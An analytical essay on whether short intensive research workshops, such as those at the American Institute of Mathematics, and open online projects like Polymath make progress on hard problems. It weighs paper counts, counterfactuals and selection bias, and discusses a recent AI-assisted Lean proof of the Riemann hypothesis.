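# Do short, intensive research workshops make progress on hard problems?

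## What a research workshop is and how its success can be judged

A research workshop is a meeting of a few days to a few weeks at which people mainly work on problems together instead of hearing talks. Mathematicians, ecologists, programmers and AI safety researchers hold them. Organizers usually believe that a group that spends a week together on one hard problem will get further than its members would have at home. This belief is hard to test because nobody can see what the same people would have done with the week otherwise.

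A workshop is one kind of sprint, which here means any short, full-time burst of work on one problem, by a group or by one person. The alternative is sustained solo work, in which one person spends months or years on a problem, sometimes with an occasional partner. Researchers choose between the two when they are invited to a workshop. Funders make the same choice on a larger scale, especially in mathematics, where there are few laboratories to pay for and much of the money goes to workshops, conferences and institutes (*Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*, Scientific American). By May 21, 2025, the US National Science Foundation had awarded mathematics only $32 million for the year, compared with a ten-year average of $113 million by that date. The foundation had planned to put up to $200 million over five years into its mathematics institutes but awarded about $74 million.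 One of the recipients, the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), runs only short collaborative programs and expects to afford about half the workshops it had planned (AIM, 2026).

Participants' time costs more than their travel. The Arctic Data Center (2017), an archive for polar research, allowed up to $54,600 in travel, lodging and meals for a group of 15 to meet twice for five days. Those meetings also take up 150 working days, about seven months of one researcher's time. Since a week-long workshop can take roughly as much labour as one researcher working alone for a few months, it is fair to compare what each produces.

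### The formats

| Format | People | Length | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-day mathematics workshop | Up to 28 | Monday to Friday, once | Start work on open problems with new collaborators |
| Returning small team | 4 to 6 | One week a year, up to three times | Carry one ambitious research program forward |
| Open online project | Anyone who cares to comment | Until the problem falls or interest fades | Solve one stated problem through many small public contributions |
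| Hackathon | Small teams | Usually 24 to 72 hours | Build something the team can show |
| Repeated working group | About 10 to 20 | Several meetings of a few days over a year or more | Combine existing data and ideas into papers and datasets |
| AI alignment camp or fellowship | Project teams, or fellows with mentors | 10 to 12 weeks | Produce research and bring people into the field |

Workshops of the same size and length can be run quite differently. AIM says its workshops are similar in size and length to those at Oberwolfach, the German mathematics institute, but have fewer talks and leave the afternoons to small groups. Michelle Manes, AIM's deputy director, told Pasadena Now that it is not enough to put people in a room and hope (*AIM Workshop Expands Collaborative Research in Arithmetic Dynamics*, 2025). A finding about week-long workshops may therefore hold for one format but not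 another.

AIM calls its returning small team a SQuaRE, for Structured Quartet Research Ensemble. According to AIM's *SQuaREs*, members may already be collaborators or may use the week to start collaborating. A working group has more people and more meetings. NESCent's *Working Groups*, from a US center for evolutionary science, specifies 10 to 12 participants who meet three or four times in two years, for three to five days each time. The LTER Network Office's *2026 Request for Synthesis Working Group Proposals*, for groups that combine data from long-running ecological field sites, offers up to three meetings of up to 15 people and the help of a data analyst. Members are expected to sustain the work by meeting online in between.

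Hackathons began in the early 2000s, when junior developers wrote software in ad-hoc teams for pizza and perhaps a job offer. They now also take place in science, government and libraries. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (Falk, Nolte and colleagues, 2022) defines them as time-bounded, participant-driven events in which teams try to make an artifact they can share. Their length and size vary with the organizers' purpose, and teammates have often never met. According to *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (Pe-Than and Nolte, 2019), student hackathons in the biggest league alone draw over 65,000 people a year.

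An open online project has no meeting room or timetable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the format in a 2009 essay, which Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes at length. Gowers asked participants to post short comments, even undeveloped or probably wrong ones, rather than go away for a month and return with ten polished pages. This style of working is nearly the opposite of solo work, even when the project lasts as long.

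Training programs in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, last for months. AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026, with teams working on projects chosen beforehand. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, has a 12-week session in early 2027 and offers extensions of a further 6 to 12 months. Neither is a research workshop in the sense used here, but they show what people attempt when they have three months instead of five days.

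### Three outcomes

Any of these events can be judged by what it produced, whether the participants kept working together, and how good the ideas were. An event can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

Output is the easiest to measure. Institutes count linked papers, meaning publications that the authors or the institute attribute to a workshop. The LTER Network Office, for example, tells its groups to cite its support in print and to report their papers, datasets and software. Such a count gives a minor note the same weight as a major theorem. It also doesn't show the follow-through, the work people do on a workshop's ideas after it ends, which may take two years after a one-week workshop. And the authors decide what to attribute, so the count can include a paper that was half written before the meeting.

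Some useful results never appear on a list of a workshop's products. Gowers remarked that if somebody quickly persuaded him his starting idea was hopeless, that "would be great", because he could stop thinking about it. A week spent ruling out a bad approach may save participants months of work without producing a paper. Falk and colleagues consider it acceptable, and sometimes even desirable, for a hackathon team to make nothing. Other results come later. NCEAS, the ecology center in Santa Barbara that popularized the working group, says in its *Proposal Planning Guidance* (2024) that concrete products come mostly from a group's later meetings, so a count after the first meeting would find little.

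AIM's own staff care most about later collaboration. Donaldson, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, do not expect participants to solve the problems during the week. They call a workshop successful if most participants start on new problems, typically with new collaborators, and continue the work long afterwards. Researchers usually measure this by searching publication databases for joint papers or by asking the participants. Counting joint papers misses collaborations that never publish and doesn't measure the quality of the work. It also includes pairs who would have worked together without the workshop, since thirty specialists in one corner of number theory already read each other's papers and go to the same conferences.

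Idea quality is the outcome that matters most for hard problems, but it has the weakest measures. Citations arrive late and depend on the size of the field. Experts can rate ideas sooner, but they disagree, and they may rate an idea higher if they know it came from a famous institute. Prizes identify only the best work. AIM's Alexanderson Award, for example, goes to an outstanding article that arose from AIM's own activities, so it doesn't measure the quality of a typical workshop. All of these measures are especially poor for new concepts and definitions, which can go unused for a decade before anyone sees their purpose.

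Programs tend to report what they can count. MATS lists more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations, and says that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. These are real achievements, but many of the 631 people behind them wanted to work on AI safety before they applied, and the figures cannot show how many would have entered the field without the program.

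### What would have happened anyway

The missing quantity is the counterfactual, or what the same people would have produced without the event. On Manifund, a site where projects raise charitable funding, former AI Safety Camp participant Ariel Gil guesses that without the camp he would have entered the field full-time at least a year later. He can't know this, but estimating the delay is sensible because an event may bring work forward without adding to it. Donaldson and colleagues likewise want major progress to come "more quickly than it otherwise might have been".

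"Without the event" can also mean either an ordinary week of teaching and email or a free week spent alone with the problem. The LTER Network Office lists time away from day-to-day demands among the advantages of meeting at its center, but a person could get that time without a workshop. If a workshop leads to more progress than an ordinary week, the cause may be the free time rather than working with others. Only a comparison with a free week alone can separate the two effects.

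Comparing a workshop's participants with rejected applicants can greatly overstate its effect. Suppose 100 mathematicians apply to a workshop and the organizers admit 25. Over the next two years, those admitted write 3 papers each on average, and those rejected write 2. The workshop seems to have added one paper per person, or 25 in all. But the organizers picked productive people, who would have written 2.8 papers each without the workshop. The selection effect, the difference that comes from who got in, is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8 papers per person. The workshop's own effect is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 papers per person, or five in all. Now suppose the participants credit the workshop with 15 papers. Since it added only five, the other ten replaced papers they would have written on something else. The count doesn't show whether those ten were better or worse than the papers they replaced.

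This kind of selection is normal. Organizers of an AIM workshop propose three quarters of the participants, and the rest come from open applications. Topics are selected too. AIM (2025) reports 191 proposals in one year across its programs, while AIM's *Focused Collaborative Research* puts the usual yearly intake at about 20 workshops and 25 new SQuaREs. Selection bias can also work against a program. MATS says it looks for people whom the usual routes overlook, so comparing them with established researchers would make a good program look bad.

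Survivorship bias also distorts how workshops are judged. If the invented institute runs 40 workshops and two lead to theorems that people still discuss ten years later, those two will appear in every history and grant application, and hardly anyone will describe the other 38. A reader of the histories would think that workshops nearly always succeed, when the rate was 5%. Open online projects have the same problem. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), written by participants in the best-known of the later projects, notes that those launched after the first had "varying degrees of success". Survivorship bias makes solo work look better just as much. Prospect's *Go figure* recalls Andrew Wiles, who worked alone in an attic for seven years and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but magazines do not profile mathematicians who work alone for that long and prove nothing.

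### Two kinds of problem

A well-posed problem has a fixed statement and a solution that people can check. A conjecture is the standard example. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon's (1973) first criterion for a well-structured problem is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Proving a theorem comes close to meeting this criterion, given a mechanical proof checker. Designing a house does not, because the architect starts without a settled test for the right house.

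In an open conceptual problem, researchers still lack the right question or the right definitions. Nate Soares (2018) gives infinity as an example in *2018 Update*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 talked nonsense about infinity, but after Georg Cantor's work an ordinary student could think about it clearly. Soares writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he thinks AI alignment is still at the earlier stage because words such as "optimization" and "aiming" do not yet have precise enough meanings.

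How to judge a workshop depends heavily on whether its problem is a conjecture or a conceptual one. A group working on a conjecture can usually find out whether its proof works by the end of the week or within some months. A group working on a conceptual problem may agree on a definition that later turns out to be useless, and the agreement will have felt like real progress. Participants' enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence of success on conceptual problems, and it takes longer to find out whether the workshop succeeded. The line between the two kinds is not sharp, though. Simon argued that problems mostly start out ill structured and become well structured as somebody prepares them for solving, and that much of the effort goes into this preparation. A group that turns a vague problem into a conjecture has done something valuable, even if it hasn't solved anything.

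Whether a problem splits into parts is separate from how precisely it is stated. A vague ecological question may split into datasets that members clean separately, while a precise conjecture may not split at all. Gowers gave the search for a new largest prime as an example of a problem that splits, since thousands of computers can each take a share. He was interested in problems with no natural subtasks, where extra people help only if one of them happens to have the idea or already knows that a proposed lemma is false. Adding people should help most when the work can be divided, so success on divisible problems is a poor guide to how workshops will do on others.

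### What each kind of evidence can show

Linked papers, project archives and code repositories show what happened and how often, including the weeks that produced nothing if the archive is complete, but they can't show what would have happened without the workshop. Case histories can follow one idea from a conversation to its later use, but they can't give a success rate, because historians pick cases whose outcome they already know. Surveys can capture things that leave no public trace, such as friendships and abandoned plans, but they depend on memory and on who replies. Comparing scientists with their own earlier work removes fixed differences between people, though someone may join a group just as their career is taking off. Matching them with similar scientists helps only for the traits that the researchers measured. Experiments that randomly assign who meets whom deal with selection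 directly. Natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a cancelled conference determines who meets, do so less securely. Both tend to study brief encounters and outcomes that are easy to count, so applying their results to a week of joint work on a hard problem requires further argument. Laboratory studies offer the cleanest test of whether working together helps, because they can compare a group with a nominal group, the same number of people working separately with their results pooled afterwards. However, the tasks usually last minutes, and the participants are seldom experts who have spent years on the problem.

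## Week-long mathematics workshops and the papers that follow them

AIM has run several hundred week-long workshops in the same format and lists the papers that followed, which makes it the best documented case in mathematics. The format came out of a conference on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Two technology entrepreneurs, John Fry and Stephen Sorenson, had founded AIM in 1994 and recruited a board of mathematicians, who at first had few ideas for projects. In 1996 Brian Conrey, who later became AIM's director, proposed gathering the world's experts on the hypothesis. He commissioned talks on tools that might help with unsolved problems, instead of the usual talks on the speakers' latest results, and left time for open discussion. At the meeting, in Seattle, he asked the speakers whether mathematicians would work together in this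 way, and according to Donaldson and colleagues, many doubted it.

When the National Science Foundation began to fund the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) in 2002, many mathematicians still doubted that anyone could deliberately create new collaborations week after week in every branch of mathematics. More than 5,000 mathematicians have since attended at least one AIM workshop.

### The week at AIM

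Preparation starts about a year ahead. AIM wants each workshop to have a narrow goal, and it uses the list of possible participants to check this. The organizers of a workshop for 28 people should name 15 to 20 in their proposal. If they can easily name 30, AIM takes it as a sign that the goal is too broad.

Each morning has two talks, which the organizers commission to introduce a tool or a point of view. They schedule talks only for the first three days and choose the rest during the week, depending on how the work develops. At her first AIM workshop, in 2008, Michelle Manes learned on Wednesday that she would speak on Thursday, about a paper she had built on in her dissertation. The audience kept interrupting with questions because people wanted to use the result. Speakers plan for about 50 minutes but usually take 75 or more. AIM has tried scheduling more talks and found that they left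 too little time for joint work.

On Monday afternoon the whole group spends about three hours making a list of open problems. Someone describes a problem from their seat, and the others suggest special cases, references or a better formulation. Only the moderator may write on the board, and only once the problem seems clear. A session produces between 8 and 38 problems, and a note-taker writes up careful versions that AIM publishes. The staff also tried letting people write up their own problems, sending small groups off to think of some, and taking problems down as dictated. They say all three led to less discussion and duller lists.

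From Tuesday to Friday the afternoons belong to small groups. AIM forms them by a vote after lunch:

1. The organizers write about ten problems on the board, say that the aim is to form groups of four to six, and describe each problem briefly.
2. In the first round, people vote for every problem they would be happy to work on that afternoon. The organizers write the totals next to the problems.
3. In the second round, each person has one vote. The organizers start with the problem that got the fewest votes in the first round and finish with the one that got the most.
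4. Three or more votes make a group. Two people can go ahead as a pair or take their votes back. Someone who votes alone gets the vote back and can use it on a later problem.

Donaldson and colleagues say they can't really explain why this works. A likely reason is the order in which problems are called in the second round. Suppose that 15 of 28 people would be happy to work on problem A and only four on problem B. If the organizers called A first, some of the four would probably choose it too, and B would be dropped. When they call B first, the four can see from the first column that others are interested, and they risk nothing by voting for it, because they get their votes back if it fails. The people who want A lose nothing by waiting. The rules don't limit the size of the last group, though, so a very popular problem could still end up with ten people.

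Twenty-eight people in groups of four to six make five to seven groups, so several of the ten problems get no attention on a given afternoon. Those problems can come back the next day, when everyone votes again. People can therefore leave a dead end after a few hours without abandoning a project they had promised to finish. In AIM's early years, participants resisted the small groups and asked to stay together or hear more talks.

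On Friday, the groups settle who will keep working together after the workshop. Because people may have moved between problems during the week, AIM requires a clear way to opt in, and anyone who opts in to a group is welcome. These decisions matter because AIM judges a workshop by the new collaborations and faster progress that follow it, rather than by what the groups solve that week.

That is a demanding standard, and AIM has not published how often its workshops meet it. Donaldson and colleagues, who run these workshops and have watched hundreds of them, write that the format works "with great consistency". Their experience is good evidence on small choices, such as who should write on the board, but much weaker evidence on whether the workshops sped up progress.

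### Papers per week of attendance

In the abstract of National Science Foundation award 1929334, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, AIM says that over the previous decade its workshops led to an average of 2.7 publications each and its SQuaREs to 3.9. The award began in July 2020, so the decade is roughly the 2010s.

Dividing the time people spent at AIM by the number of linked papers gives a rough price:

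| | Workshop | SQuaRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 28 | 4 to 6 |
| Weeks at AIM | 1 | 3 |
| Person-weeks of attendance | 28 | 12 to 18 |
| Linked papers | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Person-weeks per linked paper | 10.4 | 3.1 to 4.6 |

By these figures, a SQuaRE takes less than half as much attendance per paper as a workshop. This does not mean that AIM should turn its workshops into SQuaREs.

The number of papers per meeting is hard to work out, partly because AIM sometimes uses the word SQuaRE for a team and sometimes for one week's meeting. The abstract describes plans for 262 SQuaREs in five years, but AIM usually accepts about 25 new teams a year, so most of the 262 must be return visits. If the average of 3.9 papers were also per meeting, a team that met three times would write nearly 12, which is hard to believe. The average is probably per team, but the abstract doesn't make this clear. Some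 teams meet only once or twice, which would further reduce the apparent meeting time per paper.

The table also leaves out the work that people do after they go home, which is most of the work. If each linked paper takes three authors six more weeks each, or 18 person-weeks, a workshop paper would take about 28 person-weeks in all and a SQuaRE paper about 22. The SQuaRE's advantage would shrink from nearly three to one to about 1.3 to one. The ten person-weeks also aren't comparable to the months that a mathematician working alone spends on a paper, because the solo figure includes all of the work and the workshop figure only the beginning.

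The two programs differ most in who comes. Members of a SQuaRE have already picked their partners and agreed on a research program, and some teams have worked together for years. A workshop deliberately brings in people who haven't worked together. An established team would probably publish more per week wherever it met. Donaldson and colleagues add that the SQuaRE program itself grew out of productive collaborations from earlier workshops, so a SQuaRE can receive credit for a partnership that a workshop began. If one workshop in five led to a SQuaRE with average output, counting those papers for the workshop would raise the workshop average from 2.7 to about 3.5.

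The average also doesn't show what a typical week produces. Workshops would average 2.7 papers if nearly all of them led to two or three, but also if three quarters led to none and the rest to eleven each. A paper may also come only partly from a workshop, which a count of papers doesn't show. For example, AIM described the winner of its 2024 Alexanderson Award as a paper that "includes work arising from" a 2018 workshop.

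### Years from workshop to paper

AIM names the activity behind each Alexanderson Award paper, so the papers also show how long a major paper takes to appear.

| AIM activity | Journal publication | Years from first meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop on the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang equation, October 2011 | 2014 | 3 |
| Workshop on classifying fusion categories, March 2012 | 2016 | 4 |
| SQuaRE on dynamical André–Oort questions, 2016 to 2019 | 2020 | 4 |
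| SQuaRE on generating series for special cycles, 2014 to 2016 | 2020 | 6 |
| Workshop on discrete geometry and automorphic forms, 2018 | 2021 | 3 |
| Workshop on Sarnak's conjecture, December 2018 | 2023 | 5 |

A funder who checked after two years would have missed all six papers. Journal publication accounts for some of the delay. Mathematicians usually post a preprint long before a journal prints the paper, so the ideas were ready sooner than the table suggests. These are also AIM's best papers, and ordinary ones may come out faster. Still, the average of 2.7 is probably too low for the later workshops in that decade, because their papers were still to come when AIM applied for the award.

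The 2024 winner made partial progress on a conjecture about how to spread electric charge over a sphere so that the total energy is as small as possible, when each pair of charges repels at short distance and attracts at long distance. In the version the paper studies, two points *x* and *y* on the sphere contribute an energy of |⟨x,y⟩|^p, where ⟨x,y⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them. If p is an even integer, an even spread of charge is one of the best arrangements. For every other p, mathematicians conjecture that the best arrangements always put all the charge on separate points. The paper does not prove this, but it proves that the charge can't fill any patch of the sphere, however small, which is a large step towards the conjecture. It also proves the full statement for a variety of other energy functions.

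The 2023 winner shows how hard it is to credit a workshop with a collaboration. Three of its five authors, Kaisa Matomäki, Maksym Radziwiłł and Terence Tao, had already published together in 2015, three years before the workshop on Sarnak's conjecture. The week may have brought in the other two authors, or the particular idea. But the first three had already worked on closely related questions, and might well have written a similar paper without the workshop.

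### How other institutes judge their workshops

Oberwolfach evaluates its workshops differently, through a meal where the director and the organizers discuss how the week is going and an email survey of the organizers afterwards. The Leibniz-Gemeinschaft, the association of German research institutes to which Oberwolfach belongs, most recently reviewed it in *Stellungnahme zum Mathematischen Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach (MFO)* (2024). Each year the institute holds 40 week-long workshops with about 50 people each and 12 mini-workshops with 16 or 17. A committee of 25 mathematicians accepts about half of the proposals. The institute publishes reports of the talks, but visitors decide where to publish results from their stay, and the statement by the association's senate gives no average number of papers per workshop.

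Oberwolfach controls quality mainly by selecting workshops and participants. From this, a funder can tell that strong mathematicians with good topics attended, but not whether the week made any difference to them. The senate did press the institute on one point that affects new collaborations, asking it to avoid having the same people organize workshops repeatedly within a few years and to open applications for places to mathematicians at every career stage.

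The Banff International Research Station in Canada and Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, also choose week-long workshops by competition. Dagstuhl, too, belongs to the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft and goes through the same kind of review. Banff publishes organizers' reports on their workshops. The reports are useful for finding out what people worked on, but given the lags in AIM's award papers, organizers writing soon after a workshop can't know which ideas will matter.

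Earlier reviewers also relied on judgment. The committee for the National Research Council's *U.S. Research Institutes in the Mathematical Sciences* (1999) assessed the American institutes from its members' own experience and from comments it had invited. Most of the comments concern long stays. One visitor who had spent a semester at the institute in Berkeley thought it was a mistake to expect as much from a good conference: "I needed the continuing contact over a period of time". Another had organized a year-long program in Minneapolis and said that many joint papers from it would not otherwise exist. These people chose to write in and had enjoyed their stays, so their views may not be representative. But if the semester visitor is right that understanding grows through continuing contact, a single week will do least for the people who most need to learn a new area.

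The committee's best example also concerns long programs. In the mid-1980s the Berkeley institute ran programs on operator algebras and low-dimensional topology at the same time. By the committee's account, this brought Vaughan Jones together with topologists and led him to a new way of telling knots apart, for which he later received a Fields Medal. The usual history instead places the discovery in New York in 1984, after Jones had talked with the topologist Joan Birman. Institutes and their reviewers have reason to be generous in such accounts. The committee credited the institute with the idea itself, but the Berkeley programs probably only helped people develop it quickly.

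### Workshops without a room

During the pandemic, AIM held 22 virtual workshops between August 2020 and December 2021. It used Sococo, software that shows participants a floor plan with a lobby, a lecture room and small offices they can enter. The staff kept the problem session, the vote and the afternoon groups. Donaldson and colleagues answer "Definitely not" to the question of whether the online workshops were as effective as those held in person, though they think this is the wrong question, since nobody could meet in person anyway. They blame constant distractions at home and differences in time zones. They also say that groups started work on interesting problems online and continued it long afterwards.

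An institute has no obvious motive to criticize its own workshops, so the verdict deserves some weight. But the participants were also living through a pandemic, and only controlled comparisons of virtual and in-person meetings can separate its effect from that of meeting online. In response, AIM started its Research Communities in 2021. Each has at least 40 members, and small groups meet online about once a week for as long as they like. This suits people at teaching colleges who can't travel, but it gives up the concentrated week.

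A virtual workshop in June 2024 went much better, probably because of its task. More than 30 people met online to translate algebraic geometry into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Some were experts in Lean and others in geometry. They worked on over a dozen separate pieces, and because they were spread from California to Taiwan, somebody was working at every hour of the day. The group knew that one technical theorem had to come first because several other pieces depended on it. By the time AIM reported on the workshop, the participants had submitted 56 proposed additions to Lean's shared library of mathematics, which Kevin Buzzard, one of the organizers, called "a huge number".

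The work divided easily, and a computer could check each part, so people on opposite sides of the world could build on one another's code without first understanding all of it. Extra people should help most on problems like this.

### Teaching mathematics to machines, and the reverse

Lean also brought together the people at "Lean for PDEs", a week-long workshop in October 2025. Partial differential equations (PDEs) describe things like heat and the flow of fluids. The Berkeley institute, now called SLMath, held the workshop jointly with a new institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, Roberts (2026) quotes Buzzard, a number theorist who took part by video. Buzzard said he would not normally have met specialists in these equations, but by combining his knowledge of Lean with their knowledge of the equations, they could write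 code that neither could write alone.

That argument for a workshop is more convincing than most because it is clear what the meeting added. Buzzard and an expert on fluid equations would probably not have found each other without it. However, Roberts wrote the article for SLMath, and it does not count what the week produced.

The same article also describes earlier meetings between mathematicians and AI researchers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun helped organize workshops on machine learning at an institute in Los Angeles from the late 2000s, which led to a summer school in 2012. LeCun, who was there, says the summer school "really jump-started a community" of young mathematicians in the field. But neural networks also began to beat other methods at recognizing images that year, and many of those mathematicians would surely have noticed this without a summer school. The school may have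 brought them into the field a year or two earlier.

The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) held its first workshop on AI for mathematics from 27 to 30 May 2026. About 40 people came from universities and companies such as Anthropic and Harmonic. On the first afternoon they made a list of problems, as usual at AIM workshops. In AIM's *AI and number theory*, the organizers had promised a curated list of number theory problems, several of which they would turn into official benchmarks with a note on how far AI could currently get. The list normally gives the afternoon groups problems to work on, but here it was one of the workshop's main products, and AI developers who had not attended could work on its problems too.

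According to Caltech, which houses AIM, the problems ranged from ones that would take some effort to ones that number theorists had failed to solve for generations. Alex Meiburg, an organizer who works at Harmonic, said that AI could do coding in half an hour that might take a mathematician a couple of weeks. If so, a group that guesses a formula could test it on thousands of cases the same afternoon, instead of having to go home and find someone to write the program. Groups would then drop more bad ideas during the week. Michele Tarquini, a physics student who attended, was more cautious and said that it takes time to find the right tool for a problem and to learn whether an approach is useful.

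Open lists like this one also mean that a linked paper may not be by workshop participants. If an AI system solves a problem from AIM's list a month later, the workshop still deserves some credit for choosing and stating the problem well.

### The Riemann hypothesis, thirty years later

On 20 November 2026, less than six months after the workshop, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AIM began with a meeting on this problem, which raises the question of whether that meeting helped.

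Donaldson and colleagues say that the 1996 conference started decades of joint work on a link between the Riemann zeta function and random matrix theory. The zeta function is zero at infinitely many points, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. The spacing of these zeros looks much like the spacing of eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from a matrix, when the matrix is large and has random entries. The American Institute of Mathematics held further meetings on the hypothesis in 1998 and 2002, and it counts a 2018 meeting in Bristol as the fourth in the series.

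The proof seems to have come from elsewhere. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times over at every solution he wanted to count. Such a function can vanish only a limited number of times in total, which limits the number of solutions. The method is hard to copy for whole numbers because the test for repeated vanishing uses derivatives, and a whole number has no derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with long chains of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, lists the other main tools as Galois representations and bounds on Galois cohomology, which belong to the algebraic side of number theory,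 and does not list random matrices.

Workshops may still have made a smaller contribution to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some of that work must have begun at workshops of some kind. Michael Rubinstein, who helped organize AIM's workshop in May, has been checking the proof and writing a guide to it. The second version of his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) includes a census of the published results that the proof uses. Asking the authors where each result in such a census started would be a better test of what workshops contribute than any institute's own list. It would still miss whatever Claude learned in training from papers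 that the proof never uses directly.

Some of the same people were involved in both cases. Alpöge thanks Radziwiłł, who co-wrote AIM's award paper, and Peter Sarnak, whose conjecture was the subject of the workshop that led to it. But leading number theorists mostly know each other, so this is weak evidence for the influence of any one workshop.

Alpöge's way of working is more relevant to the choice between workshops and sustained solo work. The first step in his timeline dates from 6 October, and he had the proof about six weeks later, late on the Sunday before he released it. As a student he had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful for it. So the proof came from a sprint by one person and an AI system after years of preparation. The concentrated effort did not require a gathering of colleagues, though this is a single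 case, and people know about it because it succeeded.

The questions that grew out of the 1996 meeting have outlasted the hypothesis, because knowing that the zeros lie on a line is not enough to work out how they are spaced along it. AIM plans a workshop on random matrices and related functions for 14 to 18 December 2026.

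## The Polymath projects and other open online work on mathematical problems

On 1 February 2009 Timothy Gowers tried out the format he had proposed by posting a problem on his blog, with some rules and 38 brief observations, and inviting anyone to comment. By 2018 there were 16 numbered Polymath projects, which all work in much the same way. An organizer states a problem and opens a blog thread, and people post short comments. After about 100 comments the organizer sums up and starts a new thread. A wiki collects references and longer arguments. If the group writes a paper, it usually signs it D.H.J. Polymath, and the threads stay online as a record of who contributed what. In the essay that Nielsen reproduces, Gowers expected this record to make people hurry to post a good idea before somebody else did, instead of hiding it from rivals.

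Unlike a workshop, a Polymath project lets people collaborate without setting aside a week or meeting in one room. The work is concentrated in time, often with dozens of comments a day, but participants stay at home and mostly keep up their usual jobs. If such projects succeed, sharing a room can't be essential. In Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010), the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez expects that something will still be lost, because mathematicians at a blackboard also communicate through voice and body language.

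### Thirty-seven days on one theorem

Gowers chose a theorem that already had a proof, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. It concerns strings of a given length written with a fixed set of digits, such as 1, 2 and 3. A combinatorial line is the set of strings made by taking a pattern with a wildcard in one or more places, such as 1x3x, and replacing every x with 1, then 2, then 3, which gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. Of the nine strings of length two, a collection can include six without containing a line. The theorem states that the largest fraction of strings a collection can include without containing a line shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved it in 1991 with ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof, at first only for strings written with the digits 1, 2 and 3.

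On the first day, six people from four countries, including a high-school teacher and a graduate student, posted 24 comments. On 10 March, 37 days after the start, Gowers announced that he was confident the group had a proof of the full theorem. Nielsen, in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”*, counts 27 contributors, 170,000 words and about 800 mathematical comments by that date, or about 22 comments a day. An AIM workshop has almost exactly as many participants. Terence Tao had meanwhile started a second thread on how large a collection of short strings can be without containing a line, which led to a second paper. Writing up the main proof took about six more months.

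Six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work on Polymath1, according to Scientific American. Nobody knows how long Gowers would have taken alone. But the group's proof used a different approach from the one he had proposed, as Nielsen notes, so the others did more than fill in his details. The mathematician Tim Austin also wrote another proof of the theorem, which he credited to Polymath1's influence.

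### Studies of the comment threads

Because the Polymath work happened in public, researchers can count who did what. *The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011) is a descriptive history of Polymath1, and Pease, Martin and colleagues explain its method in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (2020). Cranshaw and Kittur took the milestones from the project's own timeline. They counted a comment as important if it was a milestone or contributed to one, set off many replies, or usefully linked other contributions. They found three leaders, including Gowers and Tao. Some people wrote very few comments, but important ones, and senior mathematicians wrote neither more nor better comments than junior ones. Nearly all the core contributors joined early, and the technical threads probably put off newcomers. The work divided well between Gowers's blog and Tao's,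 but attempts to divide it further within each blog mostly failed.

Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, took the study to show that a large collaboration can be "just as effective" as brilliant loners, but the study included no loners for comparison. In 2012, Lav Varshney tried to compare the two directly, using Polymath1's comments and five proofs by ancient Greek geometers. Any difference could come from the subject, the two thousand years in between, or the fact that a finished proof reads differently from a conversation.

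*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) compared the Polymath research projects with four mini-polymaths, which Tao had run in the same format on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Both kinds of project drew dozens of people, so the main difference was that everyone knew the Olympiad problems had solutions. Participants solved all four. In the research projects, a smaller share of the people did most of the work, and comments stayed closer to the wording of the original problem. Replies generally came faster in the mini-polymaths, but the quickest exchanges happened in the research projects.

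Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether a breakthrough can be recognized as it happens, by having algorithms try to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best algorithms did clearly better than simple baselines and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but the task was much harder than telling research comments from Olympiad ones. A comment's wording gave better clues than other people's reactions to it. If the same is true in a workshop, a group's excitement about an idea at the end of the week is a poor guide to whether the idea will matter.

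*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) covers five projects (1, 4, 5, 8 and 15), with between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active tenth of the contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. The number of posts in a day grew roughly as the number of people taking part to the power 1.46, so twice as many people would write about 2.75 times as many posts. The most active members also posted more when more occasional contributors were around. The paper's explanation is that occasional contributors make them more productive, but I find it at least as plausible that a promising idea attracts occasional contributors and also prompts the regulars to write more. The number of posts is also a poor measure of mathematical progress, since a confused group will write a lot of them.

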